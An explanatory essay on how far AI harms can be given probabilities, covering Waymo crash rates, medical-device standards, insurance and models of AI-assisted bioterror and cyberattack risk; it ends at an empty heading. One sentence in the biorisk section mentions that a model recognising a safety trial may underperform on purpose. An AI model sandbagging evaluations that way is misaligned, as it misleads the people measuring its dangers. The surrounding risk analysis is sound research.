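General-purpose AI systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many tasks, including some their developers never trained them for. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati argue in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* that this makes it hard to list the possible harms or the people who might suffer them. We can foresee that somebody will trick a system into writing malicious software, but it is much less clear how to give that a probability before many people have used the system.

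The workings of these systems are also opaque. An analyst can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that neural networks do not divide into such parts. Nuclear analysts had failure records for pumps and valves to use in their fault trees, but few of the causes that would go into a fault tree for a language model have been measured well.

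AI systems also change quickly. A new release, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can alter how a system makes decisions. Jackson and colleagues add that improved capabilities can suddenly change the probabilities an analyst has estimated, and that the outcome also depends on how people behave and where they use the system.

A chatbot's large number of users partly makes up for this. The world's reactors have run for only about 20,000 reactor-years, while a billion conversations should produce about 1,000 cases of a one-in-a-million harm. The developer may not notice these cases, since users who follow bad advice often do so after the conversation ends. A frequent, visible harm may still be easier to measure for a chatbot than for a reactor, but for a rare or new harm the analyst has neither a count of cases nor failure rates for the parts.

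### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Knight distinguished three kinds of probability. We can work out the chance of rolling a six from the fact that a die has six equal sides. To find the chance that a building will burn down, an insurer has to count fires among similar buildings. Neither method helps a manufacturer who is deciding whether to expand a factory, because there are too few similar cases to count. Knight used the word "risk" for the die and the building, where we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of cases, and "uncertainty" for the factory. He also stressed that the difference is one of degree, since the buildings an insurer groups together are never exactly alike and even an unusual factory can be compared with something.

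Stirling extends this by separating what we know about likelihoods from what we know about outcomes:

| | Clear outcomes | Unclear or disputed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Known likelihoods | Risk | Ambiguity |
| Unknown likelihoods | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

Ambiguity covers disagreement about which outcomes matter, how to measure them and how to weigh them against each other. Stirling's examples of ignorance include the damage that some apparently harmless industrial chemicals did to the ozone layer. Nobody had expected the mechanism, so regulators had no identified harm to assign a probability to.

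Stirling says the four usually occur together and offers them as an aid to thinking, not a strict classification. The four correspond roughly to the five conditions. If the event and the unit are clear but the exposure, baseline or stability is missing, the problem is uncertainty, and more data may reduce it. More data may not help when people disagree about the event or the unit, which is a problem of ambiguity.

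In an earlier article, *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling accepts that risk methods can work for road and airline safety statistics and for familiar diseases, but he is more critical of their use in energy policy. He describes 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave tiny error ranges or none, yet the studies' results differed by many orders of magnitude and overlapped so much that they could justify almost any ranking of the technologies.

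This is a problem for the argument that risk estimates are good for comparisons even when the absolute numbers are wrong. The teams that studied the ammonia plant largely agreed on which failures were most likely, but they were ranking similar failures at one site, while the energy studies had to put a price on very different harms.

### The Bayesian reply

Stirling supports his view by quoting the Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti as saying that probabilities "do not exist", but de Finetti meant something quite different. In his 1974 preface, which appears with notes in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, he denied that probability is a property of the world, even in a game of chance. He held that a probability expresses what a person believes, so it can apply to anything that person is uncertain about, including past events and digits of π they have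 not looked up.

If a probability measures a person's belief, no harm is too unusual to have one. The philosopher Frank Ramsey argued in the 1920s that we can measure a belief by the bets a person would accept. He and Bruno de Finetti concluded that people whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money overall. Suppose someone thinks a disaster is 60% likely to happen and 60% likely not to happen. This person should be willing to pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one that pays $1 if the disaster happens and one that pays $1 if it does not. The tickets cost $1.20 together and only one of them pays out, so the person loses 20 cents whatever happens.

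There is also a practical argument for estimating a chance that seems unknowable. If a $1 million safeguard would certainly prevent a $1 billion loss, a company that wants the lowest average cost should buy it whenever the chance of the loss is above one in 1,000. Managers who say the chance is unknowable still have to decide whether to buy the safeguard, and either decision means acting as if the chance were above or below that threshold. If they write down a number, other people can at least challenge it. Knight conceded part of this argument, since he thought that when a person faces only a single case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to their conduct.

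According to *Towards inclusive social appraisal*, other probability theorists respond that there may sometimes be no firm basis for any particular value. The betting argument does not answer this, because it requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent with each other. Someone who thinks a disaster is 0.1% likely can be just as consistent as someone who thinks it is 50% likely.

Someone must also be able to settle the bet. We could bet on whether a reactor core will melt by 2040, but we could not sensibly bet on whether AI will have "seriously damaged" public trust by then unless we first agreed on how to measure that damage. So the Bayesian reply works well when exposure, baseline or stability is missing, but it still requires a clearly defined event. It also doesn't provide a shared unit of severity. Bets can show how much worse one person considers one outcome than another,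 but they don't provide a way to combine the views of people who disagree.

A Bayesian can assign a probability to any well-defined harm, so the important difference between harms is whether anyone can check that probability. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and we initially consider each equally likely to be right. After a year without a disaster, Bayes' theorem raises our confidence in the 1% estimate from 50% to only 52%. Reaching 95% would take 31 such years, and an AI system is unlikely to stay the same for that long. Jackson and colleagues compare this with flood risk, where analysts can test their models against records of past floods. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, which the models are meant to help prevent.

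### Three grades of estimate

AI risk estimates can be sorted into three grades by how far other people could check them: measured rates, estimates from a model, and bare judgements.

A measured rate is the number of harms divided by the amount of exposure, such as crashes per million miles. Others can check it by recounting, but it predicts next year's harms only if the stability condition holds.

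To estimate a risk with a model, analysts divide a scenario into steps, give each step a number and combine the numbers, as the Reactor Safety Study did. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to do this for AI. Once analysts have a baseline, they choose indicators, such as scores on standard tests, and use them to estimate how much AI changes each number. They then combine the results into a claim such as the chance that a year's damage will exceed a certain amount. Other people can check some of the inputs, but usually not the total.

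The links between steps are especially difficult to model, according to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). If an AI system has a 50% chance of completing each of five steps, and the steps are independent, it has about a 3% chance of completing all five. But a system that is good enough for one step may well be good enough for the others. In the extreme case, it completes either all five or none, and its chance of completing all five is 50%. Jackson and colleagues consider the assumption of independence rarely justified, but report that most current models make it.

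A bare judgement is a number someone gives without basing it on a model or a relevant count. The person may know the subject well, and we can check how their other forecasts turned out, but we cannot inspect the steps that led to the number.

Like Knight's kinds of probability, these grades differ by degree. One team in the ammonia exercise guessed most of its figure for the truck's unloading arm, so the result was formally a model estimate but in practice close to a bare judgement. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking for this by varying the uncertain inputs and seeing how much the answer changes. A guess hardly matters if tripling it barely changes the total, but if the total nearly triples too, the estimate is only about as good as the guess.

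## Which AI harms already have measured rates?

Driverless cars come closest to meeting the five conditions. Outsiders can confirm that a crash happened, the cars record every mile, and police records of human drivers provide a baseline. Severity can be measured in units such as injuries and deaths. Only stability is in serious doubt, because the companies keep changing the software and sending the cars to new places.

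Nearly all the evidence on crash rates for driverless cars comes from one company, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, and only Waymo publishes full figures. Between 2021 and 2024, driverless cars from its former rival Cruise had 41 crashes that a person might have reported to the police, but without the mileage, nobody outside the company can turn that number into a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This method can't show how often the cars crash, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

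### Comparing driverless cars with human drivers

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82% fewer than the 3.77 that human drivers would have had.

The first rate is a simple division, but the second takes more work. Waymo starts with police records from the areas where it operates and adjusts them in several ways:

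- Road type: it leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little.
- Location: it gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes.
- Reporting: it assumes that 32% of human injury crashes never reach the police, and raises the human rate to match.
- Counting: it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers involves two vehicles from the human population, but a collision between a Waymo and a human driver involves only one Waymo.

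The last adjustment is easy to overlook. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If analysts compared a driverless fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the lower figure, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look about 1.7 times as dangerous.

Waymo repeats the comparison at different levels of crash severity. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but treat the human benchmark as exact.

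| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Any airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The airbag figures are a useful check on the injury figures. Waymo's cars often drive empty, so they have fewer people inside to injure, but their airbags still deploy. Waymo also doesn't correct for unreported airbag crashes, yet the reduction is the same.

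The benchmark adds more uncertainty than chance does. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, well outside the interval in the table.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, handled the reporting problem differently. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer crashes with non-fatal injuries (interval 68% to 89%).

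The two analyses agree closely overall but much less well in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise their figure to about 1.87. The same correction makes the two benchmarks for Phoenix almost identical, so something else must explain the gap in San Francisco. The most likely cause is location, because Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area. Against a benchmark of 1.87, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%. Waymo's cars look safer than the average human driver under either benchmark, but how much safer depends on where the human drivers were driving.

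The average human driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

### Why deaths take longer to measure than injuries

In 2016 Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to go to prove themselves. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The 3/*n* rule gives the distance a car would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

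n ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the distance for injuries is about 70 times shorter. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for two harder tasks:

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no worse than that of human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
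| The rate is 20% better than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hypothetical fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo has now driven almost that far, including about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes alone.

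The estimate of 11 billion miles assumes that the cars are only 20% better than human drivers. Demonstrating a larger improvement would take far fewer miles. At the 2013 human rate, 600 million miles would bring between six and seven deaths on average, with less than a 5% chance of two or fewer. Cars that cause 80% fewer deaths would have about an 86% chance of two or fewer over the same distance. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo would reach 600 million miles in less than two years.

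Kalra and Paddock were right, though, that companies could not establish a fatality rate by test driving before they sold the cars or put them into service. Waymo has driven nearly all of its miles since it began carrying the public, so its passengers and other road users took part in the measurement.

### New roads and new software

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driving there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Route 101, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country. It was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California.

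The 82% figure covers only surface streets, so none of this contradicts it. A rate describes only the conditions in which it was measured, and these did not include freeway work zones. A crash rate also excludes near misses. If a car drives into a closed lane and hits nobody, the rate does not change, even though the workers there were in danger.

Including the freeways might not have helped much either. If 2% of Waymo's miles were on freeways and injury crashes were ten times as frequent there as on other roads, the fleet's overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.79 per million miles, still 79% below the benchmark. An analyst would have to look at the freeway miles separately to notice the higher rate there, and those miles would include few crashes.

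The ban on Waymo's freeway rides followed a June recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) adds that Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May. The regulator acted because the same dangerous behaviour recurred after an attempted fix, and it did not calculate how often a car would hit a worker.

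A crash record built up under older software also may not apply to a new release. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them up would make the results less certain. If a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes, the fleet would have to drive about 13 million miles, or three to four weeks at its early 2026 pace, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the release doubled only the rate of serious-injury crashes, the same chance of detection would take about 800 million miles, or four years, and Waymo would have replaced the software many times by then. Evidence about a new release's effect on rare crashes therefore has to come from simulations, tests and engineering review, which Waymo says it uses to check every release before deployment.

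### Medical devices

Makers of medical devices have long had to estimate risk in a similar way. Their main standard, ISO 14971, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Manufacturers often split the probability into two parts:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a dangerous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation then injures someone. If an infusion pump delivers a tenfold overdose once in 100,000 treatments, and one such overdose in ten causes serious injury, the risk is one serious injury per million treatments. The manufacturer decides whether that risk is acceptable under criteria it set in advance, often with a grid of probability and severity levels.

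P1 is hard to estimate for software, so IEC 62304, the standard for developing medical software, leaves it out when classifying software by risk. Manufacturers sort software into three classes according to the harm it could cause, and the higher classes require more rigorous development. The text in force is the 2006 edition as amended in 2015, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015). In the wording quoted by the Johner Institute, a medical device consultancy, the probability of a software failure "shall be assumed to be 1" for this classification.

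The pump's manufacturer must therefore assume that the software will order the overdose. It can count a separate mechanical limiter that blocks the dose as a safeguard, but not a belief that the software rarely makes mistakes. The FAA similarly tells aircraft designers to assume that any single component will fail. These assumptions push designers to add protection outside the part whose reliability nobody can demonstrate, and aren't forecasts that the part will fail.

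Assuming a 100% probability of failure gives a poor estimate of actual risk. The Johner Institute argues that the resulting risk will usually look unacceptable, so manufacturers should estimate how likely defects really are.

A second edition, now in preparation, moves partway towards this view. Kaestner and Furlong explain in *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304* that manufacturers will have to assume the software contains defects, but may use a lower probability that a defect causes a failure if they can justify it. If they cannot quantify that probability, they should assume the highest level. The wording may still change. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* puts publication between late 2026 and mid-2027.

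AI devices that read medical images make mistakes often enough for an ordinary clinical trial to count them. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. In its main trial, which enrolled 900 patients, it detected about 87% of the cases it was meant to find and correctly cleared about 91% of the other patients.

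A missed case does not always lead to an injury. Suppose 1,000 people with diabetes use the device and 100 of them have the eye disease, so it misses 13. Suppose also that one in 20 of the missed patients would lose some sight before their next check, and that prompt treatment would have prevented half of those losses. (Both fractions are invented.) The misses would then cause about one person in 3,000 to lose some sight.

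Whether the device causes or prevents injuries overall depends on the care patients would have received without it. If half of the 100 patients would otherwise have had no eye examination, 50 cases would have gone unnoticed instead of 13, and the device would prevent more injuries than it allowed. The trial measured only the device's error rate. The injury rate is an estimate from a model, because it also depends on how the disease progresses after a missed diagnosis and whether patients come back.

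### What insurers will cover

Insurance provides a practical test of these estimates, because an insurer that sets its price too low loses money. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, examined liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among human drivers. Compared with recent car models with modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Claims are a separate source of evidence from police reports and have different gaps, so the agreement between the two makes the crash figures more believable.

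A fleet is harder to insure when it moves to a new city or starts to use freeways. Actuaries can price this with an old technique called credibility weighting, which blends a customer's own record with the record of a broader group. Suppose human-driven cars produce 100 property claims over some distance and Waymo's cars produce 12 over the same distance. If an insurer thinks Waymo's old record deserves only half the weight in the new conditions, it will charge for 56 claims. The weight on Waymo's own record rises as its cars drive more miles there. The insurer can offer a price without knowing the new rate exactly, but claims must arrive often enough to correct its first guess.

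Insurers have been more cautious about generative AI, which writes text and produces images. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. But in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer policies, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pay for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. That assessment gives the insurer a measured baseline, much as mileage and claims do for cars.

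A known average loss can still be a poor guide to risk, because many losses may happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a one in 1,000 chance per year of a $1 million loss from a chatbot. It should expect to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will pay $20 million or more only about once in 300 years, so it can operate as an ordinary insurance business with a modest reserve. But if all the companies use the same underlying model and a single fault affects them all, the insurer could pay nothing for centuries and then owe $10 billion at once. Ordinary insurance doesn't work that way, even though the average is still $10 million a year.

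But an exclusion is weaker evidence than a price. An insurer may refuse a risk because nobody can estimate it, because the losses would all happen at once, or because customers would not pay the premium that a good estimate required.

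## Can AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks be given a probability?

As far as anyone knows, no lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, so analysts cannot calculate a rate from past cases as they do for car crashes. Cyberattacks happen every day, but the records are incomplete because criminals do not disclose their failed attempts and many victims do not report their losses. Analysts therefore break an attack into parts, estimate each part and multiply the estimates.

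Attacks meet two of the five conditions fairly well. Their severity can be measured clearly in deaths and dollars, and people can usually agree that an epidemic or a theft has happened, though they may disagree about whether an epidemic was deliberate. The other three conditions are harder to meet. Nobody has a full count of attempted attacks, the baseline rate of the worst ones is close to zero, and both AI systems and attackers keep changing.

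### Multiplying the parts of an attack

Most attack models are versions of one formula:

yearly harm = capable attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

If 200 criminal gangs each attack 50 companies a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $500,000, the yearly harm is $100 million. If AI raised all four numbers by 20%, the harm would slightly more than double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). An analyst who looked at only one of the numbers would see a 20% increase. For a very rare attack, the number of attempts per attacker is a tiny fraction, which is easier to think of as the share of capable people who try in a given year.

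Where records are missing, the numbers come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting estimates from experts. In a Delphi study, the experts first answer separately, then see each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a version that adds a discussion between the two rounds. Each expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow when asked for a set confidence level, such as a 90% range. Letting them choose the range first and then state their confidence in it is supposed to reduce this error.

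The analyst then combines the ranges for every part of the attack using a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each range, favoring likelier values, and multiplies the chosen values together. It repeats this many thousands of times and sorts the results. The middle result is the median, and the span between the lowest 5% and the highest 5% is a 90% credible interval.

The median can be far below the average. If an attack is equally likely to cost $100,000, $1 million or $10 million, the median is $1 million but the average is $3.7 million. Estimates of the harm from attacks are usually lopsided in this way, because harm can't fall below zero but could be enormous.

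### GovAI's model of a lone attacker

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, gives the most detailed public estimate for biological attacks. The estimate covers attacks in which one to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, start an epidemic and kill more than 10,000 people.

The report compares today's risk with the risk in a hypothetical future. In that future, a controlled trial finds that AI help lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory. AI also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates "satisfactory". With no new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% credible interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000.

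We can check the central figures by multiplying the report's own inputs. Where AI changes an input, the table gives the value before and after:

| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
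| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attempts per year | 0.0059 → 0.0117 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0003 → 0.0104 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.0077 attempts a year before AI and 0.0564 after. Righetti gives each attempt about a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15% before AI and 1.1% after. Both are close to the published figures.

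The report's summary labels the third row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the body uses it as the share who get through. In the body, 22,000 of the 33,000 biology PhDs who could make a virus remain after this step, or about two-thirds. The body also gives PhDs the higher figure because they would find the obstacles easier to overcome. The summary's label must be a mistake. A reader who followed the label would get almost the same answer for today, 0.17%, but 2.7% for the future with AI.

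The calculation also shows which groups the risk comes from. Before AI, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the expected attempts, although there are very few of them. With AI, science and engineering graduates account for about 60%. The number of capable people grows roughly elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable belong to groups that are less likely to try.

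Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that people without a biology PhD will be twice as likely to try once they know that AI improves their chances. Without that doubling, the risk with AI would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The assumption is reasonable, but it concerns motives, so no trial of AI's abilities could test it.

### Why the multiplied deaths are twice the published deaths

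With the report's central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the same multiplication gives about 3,800 deaths a year before AI and 28,000 after. The published numbers are 2,000 and 14,000.

The difference arises because the published results are medians, while some of the inputs are averages. Righetti puts the deaths from an epidemic between 100,000 and 10 million. If that range has a lognormal shape, which is often used for quantities that are uncertain by a large factor in either direction, its median is 1 million and its average is about 2.7 million. The central figure of 2.5 million is therefore close to an average, so multiplying the inputs gives a higher answer than the simulation's median, which mostly reflects the smaller epidemics.

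The same problem affects the count of capable people. The report lists 22,000 PhDs, 100,000 graduates and 49,000 others, which add up to 171,000, but gives the total as 89,000. This is probably because the three group figures are averages and the total is a median.

A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the average number of deaths, which is what "expected deaths" normally means. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, their averages are about four times their medians, or about 8,000 deaths a year before AI and 58,000 after. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. On the same assumption, using averages instead would make that figure roughly four times as large.

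### Where the inputs come from

There is good evidence for some of the inputs. Education statistics show how many people have the relevant degrees, and past natural epidemics give an idea of how many people an artificial one might kill.

The share of people who would try is much less certain. Righetti estimates it by comparison with other rare acts of violence. About two past attempts to obtain biological weapons in 30 years seem comparable, which suggests 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. Plots to assassinate American presidents suggest about 0.1 per million people. A survey of experts and forecasters gave 1 to 100 per million for biology PhDs, but Righetti found some of the answers unreasonably high and settled on 0.3 per million. Using the bottom of the survey's range, 1 per million, would raise today's risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.43%.

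Public records may also miss most attempts. They show about 0.3 cases a year in the United States involving the poison ricin, but some specialists told Righetti that more than 10 people a year intend to use it. Intelligence agencies may know more about this than academics.

The chance that an attempt causes an epidemic is itself the product of three judgements, of 40%, 50% and 80%. The result is 16%, which the report rounds to 20%. The report does not explain the three judgements in full, because the details could help an attacker. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking one of the inputs that most affect the final probability. An error of a factor of two in the 20% would cause an equal error in the final probability.

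### What other experts estimated

Righetti asked six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting, to review the model and give their own numbers. Their final answers could depart from the formula. Their median estimate of yearly risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of deaths per year rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

A larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters about 2028. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

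| Who estimated | Epidemic | Future AI can | Yearly risk today | With that AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attacker, over 10,000 deaths | Help graduates with laboratory work and planning | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's 11 reviewers | Same | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts | Any human cause, over 100,000 deaths | Match top virologists on a test | 0.3% | 1.5% |

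These answers are not independent, which makes their similarity less reassuring. The reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which may have drawn their numbers towards the report's. The larger survey supplied evidence for several of the model's inputs, and its organisers recommended the five superforecasters from among its participants.

The medians also leave out serious disagreement. Some of the 11 reviewers gave 90% ranges that did not overlap. Among the six specialists, the median risk of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but the median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. This can happen because the median for each question may come from a different person, so a panel's medians need not be consistent with each other in the way one person's answers should be.

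One of the survey's forecasts has proved wrong. Most respondents thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study behind the survey results, found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already matched them, so a condition the study described had been met.

If we take the experts' answers literally, the yearly risk is now 1.5%. But the experts might instead decide that the test is easier than they thought, and so a weaker sign of danger. Some evidence supports this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that AI helps a great deal with biological knowledge, but that its measured help with the whole process remains low and uncertain and does not rise steadily from one model to the next. These measurements may also be too low, because a model that recognises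 a safety trial may do worse on purpose.

The mistake about timing doesn't show whether the risk estimates are too high or too low, and waiting would not settle the question soon. If annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5% seem equally plausible at the start, it would take about 243 years without an epidemic to become 95% confident in the lower figure.

The estimates may be more useful for judging safeguards. The median expert in the survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. With the same AI capability, the median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Even if both percentages are wrong, the experts could still be right that these measures would remove most of the added risk.

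### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

Cybercrime should be easier to model because it is so common. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models for the research organisation SaferAI. The models cover attackers ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to governments that spy on each other. Each model uses the four-part formula and calculates the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, all of which must succeed.

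The baselines come from crime statistics, case studies and industry reports, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. To estimate uplift, the researchers asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain tasks in two standard tests of hacking skill. "Current" AI meant the best systems of October 2025, which solved 55% of the tasks in one test and 12.5% in the other.

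The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in the two rounds of the IDEA protocol. These experts assessed only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Even that model had ten uncertain numbers and five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers required 50 estimates from each expert, with ranges and reasons. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

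For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by instructing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. One human expert then reviewed the answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where both groups answered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, were up to 70% lower.

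Such differences multiply, so if the estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts by each and the damage were all 70% too low, the true total would be about 37 times the estimate. The human experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk was much larger, in some cases more than ten times as large. We don't know which group was closer to the truth, but the choice between them matters more than most of the findings about individual scenarios.

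In seven of the nine scenarios, current AI increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, it reduced the expected damage. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. Murray and colleagues found that the reduction also had a statistical cause, since the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's.

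In the earlier example, the damage is equally likely to be $100,000, $1 million or $10 million, so the average is $3.7 million. If an expert keeps the middle value but narrows the range to between $500,000 and $1.5 million, the average drops to $1 million. The estimated risk falls by almost three-quarters, even though the expert's best guess has not changed. The two reductions are therefore weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

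Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They present the results to show what such models could do and to invite criticism.

### What has changed in 2026

The AI that those models treat as "current" is already out of date. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026), the institute had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and two newer AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend. At one doubling every 4.7 months, abilities would grow about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026.

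The damage has not necessarily grown eightfold, because the uplift depends heavily on the victim's defences, which the two tests used by SaferAI do not measure. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that AI models have carried out multi-step attacks by themselves in undefended test networks, but could not yet complete a whole attack on a well-defended target.

SaferAI's modellers accept much of this criticism. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, they say that relying on two tests is probably the main limitation of their approach. Some of their experts said the test task they were given had little to do with the step they were estimating. The modellers plan to add evidence from simulated networks and incident records.

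Incident records will help estimate the probability of attacks only if they include enough detail. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks media reports of AI incidents and hazards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* notes that the annual count rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025, and that the 2026 count had already passed 4,600 by August. But these reports cover all kinds of AI problems, not just attacks, and depend on what journalists choose to write about. They also don't include the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

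Even good records of ordinary cybercrime would be of little help in estimating the probability of a catastrophe. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a July 2026 report on the American power grid considers a blackout that affects about 100 million people for roughly a week. Such a blackout would cause about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has so far. An analyst who estimated its probability from counts of fraudulent emails and stolen passwords would have to extrapolate very far.

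### Attackers adapt

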